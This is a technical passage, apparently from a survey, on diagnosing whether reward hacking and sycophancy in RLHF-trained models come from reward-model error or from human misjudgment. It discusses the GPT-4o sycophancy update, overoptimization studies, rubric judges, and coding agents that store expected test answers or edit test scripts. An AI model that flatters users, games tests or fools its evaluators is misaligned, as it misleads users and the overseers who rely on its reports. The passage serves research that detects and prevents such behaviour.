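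Preference data can also teach sycophancy when the labels mostly favor the non-sycophantic response, so counting labels would miss it. In the data from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a response that endorsed a user's false premise was chosen only 10.6% of the time when the other response did not endorse it. Sycophancy could still transfer to the trained model, depending on which pair of models had written the chosen and rejected responses.

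### When users supply the ratings

A paid labeler usually compares two responses to someone else's prompt and follows written instructions. A user who clicks thumbs-up judges a single reply to their own message, by whatever standard they like, and most users have no reason to click. Ratings of single replies also reflect both the quality of the reply and the mood of the conversation. People who share good news tend to get warm replies and may be more likely to click thumbs-up, so warm replies would get more approval even if the warmth had no effect on the ratings.

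Users may also share the mistake that a good reply would correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this conjecture, since users there strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims and the crowdworkers and annotators did not. But the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the evidence is only suggestive.

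A reward model can predict users' reactions well and still be a poor guide for training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one trained to predict when users would give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a model, the reward model's predictions correlated with the real reaction rate at 0.95. The paper nevertheless warns against using it alone, because it mainly captures positive tone. Training on this reward would still push a policy toward charm, even though the reward model shows little sign of error, at least on average.

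### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the flattering GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

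OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and in a small trial, users of the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

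The account offers some evidence of human misjudgment. Users approved of the update, experts had doubts, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which implies that users' immediate reactions differed from what served them over time. However, the trial measured reactions to the whole update, so users may have liked the better memory and put up with the flattery.

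OpenAI's account can't rule out reward-model error, because the company didn't publish a comparison between the reward that flattering replies received and the ratings that users gave them. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures.

A third possibility is that OpenAI combined sound signals in the wrong proportions. Suppose the main signal subtracts 0.10 for flattery, the user signal adds 0.50, and each predicts its own raters perfectly. With 10% of the weight on the user signal, flattery lowers the policy's reward by 0.04. With 30%, flattery raises it by 0.08. If the KL coefficient is 0.05 and 10% of replies are flattering at the start, the first mixture would reduce that share to about 5% and the second would raise it to more than a third. The fault would lie in the developer's choice of weights, so retraining the reward models or correcting the raters would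 not be the obvious remedy.

OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by scoring matched pairs of flattering and plain replies with each reward signal separately, then showing the same pairs to users. Each user should see replies to their own messages, as the original raters did.

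## Retraining with one component changed

Scoring matched replies would show which of OpenAI's reward signals favored flattery, but not whether that signal caused the model to flatter users. The starting model may already have flattered them, or another signal may have been enough to cause it. To find out, a developer can change one part of the training process, retrain from the same starting model, and see whether the flattery returns.

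Retraining with one component changed is the strongest test of whether reward-model error or human misjudgment led to the behavior being rewarded, because the developer changes the suspected cause instead of inferring it from labels and scores. It also takes the most compute, since each change requires at least one full training run and usually several. One run should repeat the original training with nothing changed, because if the behavior doesn't return in that run, its absence after a change is weak evidence that the change removed it.

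### What each change predicts

| Change | If reward-model error taught the behavior | If human misjudgment taught it |
|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Becomes rarer if the reward model had too few examples. Remains if the labeled outputs never show the behavior. | Remains |
| The same labelers judge the current policy's outputs | Mostly disappears, because labelers reject it | Remains, because labelers approve of it again |
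| A second reward model from the same labelers | Disappears if only the first reward model made the error. Remains if both make it. | Remains |
| Experts relabel the original pairs | Remains | Disappears |
| The same labelers relabel the original pairs with more information | Remains | Disappears if they had lacked information. Remains if they judge badly even when informed. |

Collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs is often the most practical test, but it can mislead when the new labelers are fooled by a behavior the policy learned from reward-model error, as in the earlier example of padded summaries. So if a panel approves of the behavior, the developer should have experts relabel the original pairs.

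The experts need to see those same pairs. If they judge the current policy's outputs instead, the developer has changed both the people and the outputs, and either change could explain the result.

Most of the detailed evidence concerns the first three rows. OpenAI's fix for the robot hand comes closest to testing the last row.

### Simulations in which every label is correct

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced labelers with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, kept the rest for testing, and then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold score defines quality in this simulation, every label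 is correct and any gap between the proxy and gold scores is reward-model error.

As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score for best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, quality would peak at a KL divergence of 4, or about the best of 150 samples, and fall back to its starting value at 16. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

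Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment that went up to 60,000. A good fit to the original data alone would prove little, because they found these formulas by trying different curve shapes.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit, and $b$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More labels also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, although proxies of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

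In a later paper on gibberish, Zhang and colleagues cite the study for the claim that over-optimization gets worse as reward models and their training data grow, but the study found the opposite.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than those trained without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

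This design cannot detect human misjudgment, because the gold reward model both labels the data and serves as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. A simulation of both errors would need a separate ground truth, such as known answers to questions that the simulated labelers consistently get wrong.

### More labels or newer labels

The first two rows of the table are hard to separate in practice because a developer who collects labels on new outputs usually ends up with more labels too.

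*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how performance depends on the amount of preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its formula for this relationship accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it held up across changes in model size, label noise and optimization method. Because a model supplied the labels here too, the formula describes how more data reduces reward-model error, not how it affects a mistake that people share.

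*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, separates the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the current policy's outputs on 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and a new policy. One version used only the latest round's labels, which kept the amount of data constant. This version did much better than the first round at high KL divergence, where the first round's gold scores collapsed. Training on the labels from all rounds did better still. Newer labels and more labels therefore both helped, at least for these small models (the policy had 410 million parameters). The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round.

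Gao and colleagues had derived a prediction for repeated rounds. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, every stage adds $(d/k)\,(a - b\log(d/k))$, and the total is:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

The rounds add $b\,d\log k$, so each extra round helps less than the one before. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that each round continues from the previous round's final policy.

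In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, policies that restarted from the original model in each round did best. Policies that had already over-optimized recovered poorly when training continued, even with a better reward model. In one version, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

A retraining test should also restart from the original model, because a developer who corrects the reward model but continues training the faulty policy may see the behavior persist and wrongly blame the labelers.

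### Inconsistent annotators

Unlike people, the labeler in the simulations by Gao and colleagues always gave consistent labels. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of labels: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators made from different models and prompts, with the pool's choices flipped at random 25% of the time. The single GPT-4 prompt looked like a good substitute for people because it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other (65% against 66%).

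Labels from the single prompt gave a misleading picture of over-optimization. The win rate kept rising as optimization increased, whereas with labels from crowdworkers or the pool it rose and then fell.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, and simple arithmetic supports this. Flipping a quarter of the labels turns a 60-to-40 preference into 55 to 45. This halves the margin, so measuring it equally well takes about four times as many comparisons. The inconsistency comes from the labelers, but the result is reward-model error, because the reward model fails to learn what they would usually choose. More labels of the same kind should reduce this error.

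Inconsistent labels can't be the only cause of over-optimization, since Gao and colleagues also observed it with perfectly consistent labels. The comparison in *AlpacaFarm* changed the judge as well as the labels, because the single GPT-4 prompt both labeled the training data and evaluated the resulting policies.

Having the same people judge different policies avoids that problem. Crowdworkers preferred the outputs of a policy trained on the single prompt's labels to those of a reference model 50% of the time. They preferred the outputs of a policy trained on the noisy pool's labels 43% of the time, about the same as the starting model's 44%. The 7-point difference between the two trained policies is nearly three standard errors, so consistent labels seem to have produced a better policy. Training on crowdworkers' own labels did better still, at 55%.

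### Refreshed labels from real people

In the comparison of fixed and refreshed labels described earlier, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human labels for each policy and retrained the refreshed policy's reward model 19 times. The 71% preference for refreshed labels on Reddit summaries comes from the paper's introduction, but its results table gives 64%, and 65% for news summaries. The policy with fixed labels often wrote inaccurate summaries. On two simpler tasks, continuing stories cheerfully or descriptively, labelers preferred the refreshed policy only 50% and 52% of the time.

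The 14-point advantage is only moderate evidence because it comes from a single pair of training runs. In the same table, the Reddit policy with 60,000 refreshed labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so this 10-point deficit probably reflects chance variation between training runs. The standard error of the 64%, about 1.5 points with 1,024 texts, doesn't include that variation.

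Quality control was also harder with refreshed labels, so the labels used to train the two policies may have differed in quality as well as in which outputs people judged. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a better-controlled comparison at Anthropic. Crowdworkers had clearly preferred an assistant trained with refreshed labels, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two more policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset covered only the original models' outputs, while the other was an even mixture of those outputs, best-of-n outputs and outputs from policies already trained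 with RLHF. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so data quantity and settings can't explain its advantage, although this too was a single pair of runs.

In both studies, the people who judged the results came from the same pool as those who supplied the labels. Their preference for the results obtained with refreshed labels is therefore evidence that the new labels corrected reward-model error, but not that the labelers judged well.

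An earlier problem in the Anthropic project shows that retraining can also change a behavior without correcting either reward-model error or human misjudgment. Many policies answered remotely sensitive questions by recommending therapy or professional help. In conversations meant to provoke harmful replies, crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a good answer, and more labels of that kind would not have added any. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

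### Two reward models from one set of labels

Bai and colleagues also ran the split-label experiment described earlier. Writing the scores of its two reward models as sums shows what the split can detect:

$$r_1 = g + h + s + e_1 \qquad\qquad r_2 = g + h + s + e_2$$

Here $g$ is the output's true quality, $h$ is the error that labelers share, $s$ is the error that both reward models make in predicting labelers' judgments, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors unique to each model. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves $e_1 - e_2$. If the first score rises more than the second during training, the policy is exploiting $e_1$, which is reward-model error. A policy that exploits $h$ or $s$ raises both scores equally and leaves their difference unchanged. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive because the two reward models may fail in the same way.

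The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores eventually separated in every case, but larger reward models were more robust. Each reward model learned from only half of the labels, so its individual errors were probably larger than if it had learned from all of them.

A developer can turn the split into a retraining test by training a second policy against the second reward model. If only one policy shows the behavior, the likely source is an error specific to its reward model. If both show it, the source could be either kind of shared error, or a tendency the starting model already had.

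### Errors that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so two reward models built from the same one may inherit the same bias.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one with five different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. On pairs like those in the training data, reward models of the same size were about equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

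The reward models agreed much less about optimized outputs. When one reward model picked the best of n outputs, others built on the same pretrained model also tended to overrate that output, while those built on other pretrained models scored it significantly lower. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the split-label experiment may understate over-optimization, because its two reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

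Averaging several reward models, called an ensemble, removes only the errors they don't share. If each of $m$ reward models has error variance $v$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the error variance of the average is:

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of them can reduce it by more than half.

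Using an ensemble of reward models produced modest measured gains. Best-of-n summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble built on one pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble built on five raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have made some of the same errors. When the researchers used reinforcement learning and had a different language model judge the results, they found more over-optimization.

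Some behaviors persisted even when the reward was averaged over five separately pretrained reward models. After training on helpfulness labels, the policy wrote about half of its answers as lists. Summaries became about twice as long and copied more from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so averaging the scores didn't prevent them.

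They may not all be reward-model errors. Labelers had slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, so training may have amplified a human preference. Lists appeared in roughly 8% of both chosen and rejected answers, which suggests that labelers were indifferent to them, but the counts are too coarse to rule out a small preference. By the amplification formula given earlier, with a KL coefficient of 0.05, a 53-to-47 preference would raise lists from 8% of outputs to 50%.

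A developer who replaces the reward model and sees the lists return might blame the labelers too quickly, because the old and new reward models could share a bias. Building the new one from a different family of pretrained models makes a shared bias less likely, but both would still learn from the same labels.

### Setting up the retraining runs

Changing one component at a time can miss a behavior that has two sufficient causes. A developer can avoid this by testing both changes separately and together. In this hypothetical example, the figures are the percentage of outputs that show the behavior after retraining:

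| Outputs in the labeled pairs | Original labelers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From the starting model | 60% | 58% |
| From the current policy | 57% | 12% |

If a model pads its summaries, switching to expert labelers and collecting labels on padded summaries could each do little alone but together nearly remove the padding. Expert labels on ordinary summaries don't correct the reward model's error, and labels on padded summaries don't help if the labelers prefer the padding. A developer who tried each change only separately would wrongly conclude that it didn't matter which summaries were labeled or who labeled them.

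Every figure in such a table should be an average over several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose the rate varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs that differ only in their seed. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard error of about 8 points, and averaging eight runs each only reduces it to 5. Sampling thousands of outputs from one run doesn't reduce this variation between runs.

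Changing the labels can also change how strongly training optimizes the policy for reward. If labelers choose one kind of output over another 70% of the time and experts choose it 90% of the time, switching to expert labels raises the score gap the reward model learns from 0.85 to 2.2. With the same KL coefficient, that gap has 2.6 times as much weight relative to the KL penalty. A behavior might then become more common just because the experts were more consistent.

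Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling each reward model's scores to the same spread. In some experiments they also adjusted the KL coefficient by up to 2% at each step to reach a chosen divergence, because runs with the same coefficient could have very different divergences.

Other changes are easier to overlook. In the dispute over misled evaluators, the critics' ablation still used a new model and new prompts, so it couldn't show what had stopped the reward hacking. A developer who has to update the software or the starting model should first repeat the original training with the update and confirm that the behavior still appears.

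Best-of-n sampling can screen changes with less compute than full training runs. The developer samples outputs from the starting model once, then has the original and changed reward models each choose from the same samples. Because no policy is trained, random variation between training runs doesn't affect the comparison. Testing for a behavior that appears only at higher KL divergence than best-of-n reaches still requires full runs.

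## Finding the error when a model or a test does the judging

Instead of training a reward model on people's comparisons, some developers have a language model grade each output, often against a written list of criteria (a rubric), and others run software tests on the programs a policy writes. People still decide what counts as good when they write the rubric or the tests, usually before seeing the outputs. A bad output can then earn reward because the judging model misapplied the standard, or because the people who wrote it left something out.

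### Judging with the rubric and without it

Two checks separate these errors. First, people apply the judge's rubric to the same outputs. If they withhold credit that the judge gave, the judge probably misapplied the rubric. Second, experts choose the better output without seeing the rubric. If they reject outputs that satisfy it, the rubric has a gap.

Suppose the judge prefers the trained policy's output to the starting model's in 80% of pairs, experts applying the rubric prefer it in 75%, and experts without the rubric prefer it in 45%. The judge's error is then 5 points (80 minus 75), and the rubric's is 30 (75 minus 45). The developer should rewrite the rubric, since a better judge would hardly help.

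The same kind of experts should do both checks, or the second difference will also include any difference in expertise. As in the earlier experiment with extra material, each person should see different pairs in the two checks.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of both the judge and the rubric. The gap in this example is 35 points, which shows there is a problem but not whether to replace the judge or the rubric.

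Developers often check only whether a judge ranks outputs as people do, which can miss a large disagreement about how much better one output is than another. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and one human rater both preferred the AI-refined version of a program in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the judge's scores put the two versions 2.8 times as far apart as the rater's did. According to the paper, the results don't show which of them was wrong.

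### Separating judge errors from rubric gaps

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons at Scale AI, using models in place of people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model considered met. Some runs used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and others a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three reference models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

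Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three reference models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made each type of mistake in nearly the same proportion.

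The 65% share covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that most of the reward was false. It would also rise if false credits stayed constant while the policy ran out of real improvements. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the reference models' reward had leveled off, which is better evidence of exploitation. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, also lost a quarter of its earlier gain by the end of training.

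To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content, so adding material was an easy way to earn reward.

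This reversal probably overstates how much the rubrics were at fault. The judges without rubrics still had instructions to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions penalize exactly what the trained policy did. No doctors compared the answers without a rubric, so we don't know how far experts would have agreed.

The reference models are also a weak check on the strong judge, because they agree with experts only about as closely as it does. On about 3,200 medical criteria graded by experts, the reference models scored 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100 for agreement, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. When the reference models reject something the strong judge credited, either could be wrong, so the 15–21% in the table may include errors by the reference models.

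Researchers can also know the source of an error by introducing it themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed for adding known biases to a judge and studying how they lead to reward hacking during training.

### When the judge's scores rise and people's do not

A model can exploit a judge without any training, by revising its work in response to the judge's comments. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 both edit and judge college application essays over five rounds. They hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays by the same rubric. By the end, the GPT-3.5 judge's scores were well above the human graders' scores, which fell in the last round.

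The judge and the human raters used the same rubric, so the error is more likely in how the judge applied it. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human raters' scores, so GPT-3.5 could apply the rubric reasonably well, but not after sharing a history of revisions with the editor. The inflation was milder with GPT-4. Both models are now old, and the size of the effect may differ in newer ones, but rescoring final outputs with a fresh copy of the judge is still an easy test.

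Known answers can replace the human graders. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model convert pictures of tables into web code and revise the result seven times using a judge's comments. On a set of financial tables, average similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772. Quality fell just as much when Kim removed the comments and simply asked for improvements, so the rewriting itself seems to have caused the decline.

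The judge failed at choosing between versions. Picking the best of the eight versions by the correct answer would have raised the average by 0.019, but picking by the judge's score lowered it by 0.006 to 0.018, depending on how ties were broken.

The same divergence can appear in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator approved, and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator correct answers for 1% of prompts prevented the drop in accuracy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used an answer check hidden from the judge and found that the judge was scoring plausibility instead of correctness.

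A stronger model is not a safe substitute for known answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained against small judges learned to fool the larger model that had labeled those judges' training data.

Human labels can isolate a judge's bias even when no correct answer exists. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) took pairs of responses that people had rated equally good, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model. They trained some judges to favor Gemini and others to score the two equally. The judges trained to favor Gemini gave scores closer to the biased target in 93–100% of cases, and the others never did. Because people had rated the responses in each pair as equal, a judge that consistently favors one family is making an error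 relative to those ratings.

The researchers planted this bias, so the result doesn't show how common such biases are. But a developer can run the same test on any judge. With 400 tied pairs in random order, an unbiased judge would choose each family about half the time, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Choosing one family 60% of the time would be strong evidence of bias.

### Catching programs that game their tests

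A computer applies software tests exactly as written, so the developer can usually skip the first check and look for errors in the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared ways of catching programs that pass tests without solving the problem. Coding agents received 154 hard programming-contest problems and could read, run and edit the tests, except for 30% (at most ten per problem) that were hidden from them. The main comparison used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI with models from 2025. None of the agents trained on these tests, so the study shows which programs the tests would reward, but not what a model would learn from being rewarded for them.

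| Method | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 4 of the 14 programs that passed only the visible tests were honest attempts | 3 shortcut programs by Claude Code passed every test, and some programs with stored answers failed even the visible tests |
| GPT-5 reading the code | 1 on problems with sound tests, 2 on problems with faulty ones | None found on problems with sound tests, 2 on problems with faulty ones |
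| Human review | No independent check | Anything that no other method flagged |

Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem whose tests required an answer that the problem statement ruled out. GPT-5 did not see the tests, so code written to pass them looked like an ordinary mistake. Two of its false alarms involved programs that calculated the right answer and then stored only the number of decimal places each test expected.

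People reviewed just 27 cases, so "none found" means only that GPT-5 missed nothing that another method had caught. Some of the reviewers' labels are debatable. They counted one Gemini CLI run as hacking because the agent had edited the test script, even though its program was correct. Contest problems may also be unusually easy to judge. Gabor and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 1%, but they note that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported 4.6% on more complex tasks.

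Faulty tests accounted for much of the hacking. Nine of the 154 problems had tests that were wrong or rejected valid answers. Of the 14 programs that passed only the visible tests, seven were hacks, and five of those came from the nine faulty problems. The other seven programs, four honest attempts and three shortcuts, all came from the remaining problems. One faulty problem asked for any pair of numbers meeting certain conditions, but its test accepted only the pair 20250126 and 1. Storing the expected answer was almost the only way to pass, so an overly strict test can reward gaming just as a lax one can.

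### Diagnosing a program that fails only the held-out tests

Suppose a problem asks for the positions of any two numbers in a list that add up to a target, and a program passes all 20 visible tests but fails at least one of the 10 held-out tests.

The developer should first check the failed test against the problem statement. For the list 1, 4, 2, 3 and a target of 5, the program returns positions 3 and 4, but the test accepts only positions 1 and 2. Both answers are correct, so the held-out test is wrong and the program's reward was correct. The developer should replace the exact comparison with a check that the numbers at the two positions add up to the target, then score the program again.

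*UI-Mate* (2026), which covers training tasks for models that operate software, describes two checks that can find bad tests in advance. The first gives the test a different valid result, which it should accept. The second gives it a plausible but incorrect result, which it should reject.

If the held-out test is right, the developer reads the code and runs it on new inputs. The program may try every pair of numbers and run out of time on a very long list, or it may wrongly use one number twice when the target is double that number. These are ordinary bugs. The visible tests missed them, so a faulty program got full reward, but the program wasn't built around that gap. The developer can close the gap by adding visible tests for both cases.

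A program that stores the visible tests' answers exploits the gap in the tests and will fail on almost any new input, while the program that uses a number twice will fail only on inputs where the reuse affects the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) labels a response as hacking if it earns reward from a flawed check but not from the same check with the flaw removed. This works well for loopholes planted by researchers, but with incomplete tests it would also label honest mistakes as hacking, so someone still has to read the code.

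The number of failures helps in choosing which programs to read first. If the developer split the 30 tests at random and an honest program fails $k$ of them, the probability that all $k$ are among the ten held-out tests is:

$$\binom{10}{k}\Big/\binom{30}{k}$$

This is 33% for one failure, 10% for two, 3% for three and 0.2% for five. Each of the four honest programs that Gabor and colleagues found had failed a single held-out test. The calculation assumes that nobody revised the program after seeing visible tests fail. If an agent runs the visible tests and fixes the errors they reveal, a larger share of its remaining failures will be on held-out tests, even without any gaming.

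One program with stored answers shows that the tests can be gamed, but not that the policy learned to game them during training. To find out, the developer needs to sort such failures by cause for both the starting model and the trained policy. If stored answers rise from 1% of programs to 10% while honest mistakes stay at 3%, the incomplete tests are the likely source of the increase. Retraining with more complete tests would check this, as it did in the study of misled evaluators, where the original reward came from only two tests per problem.
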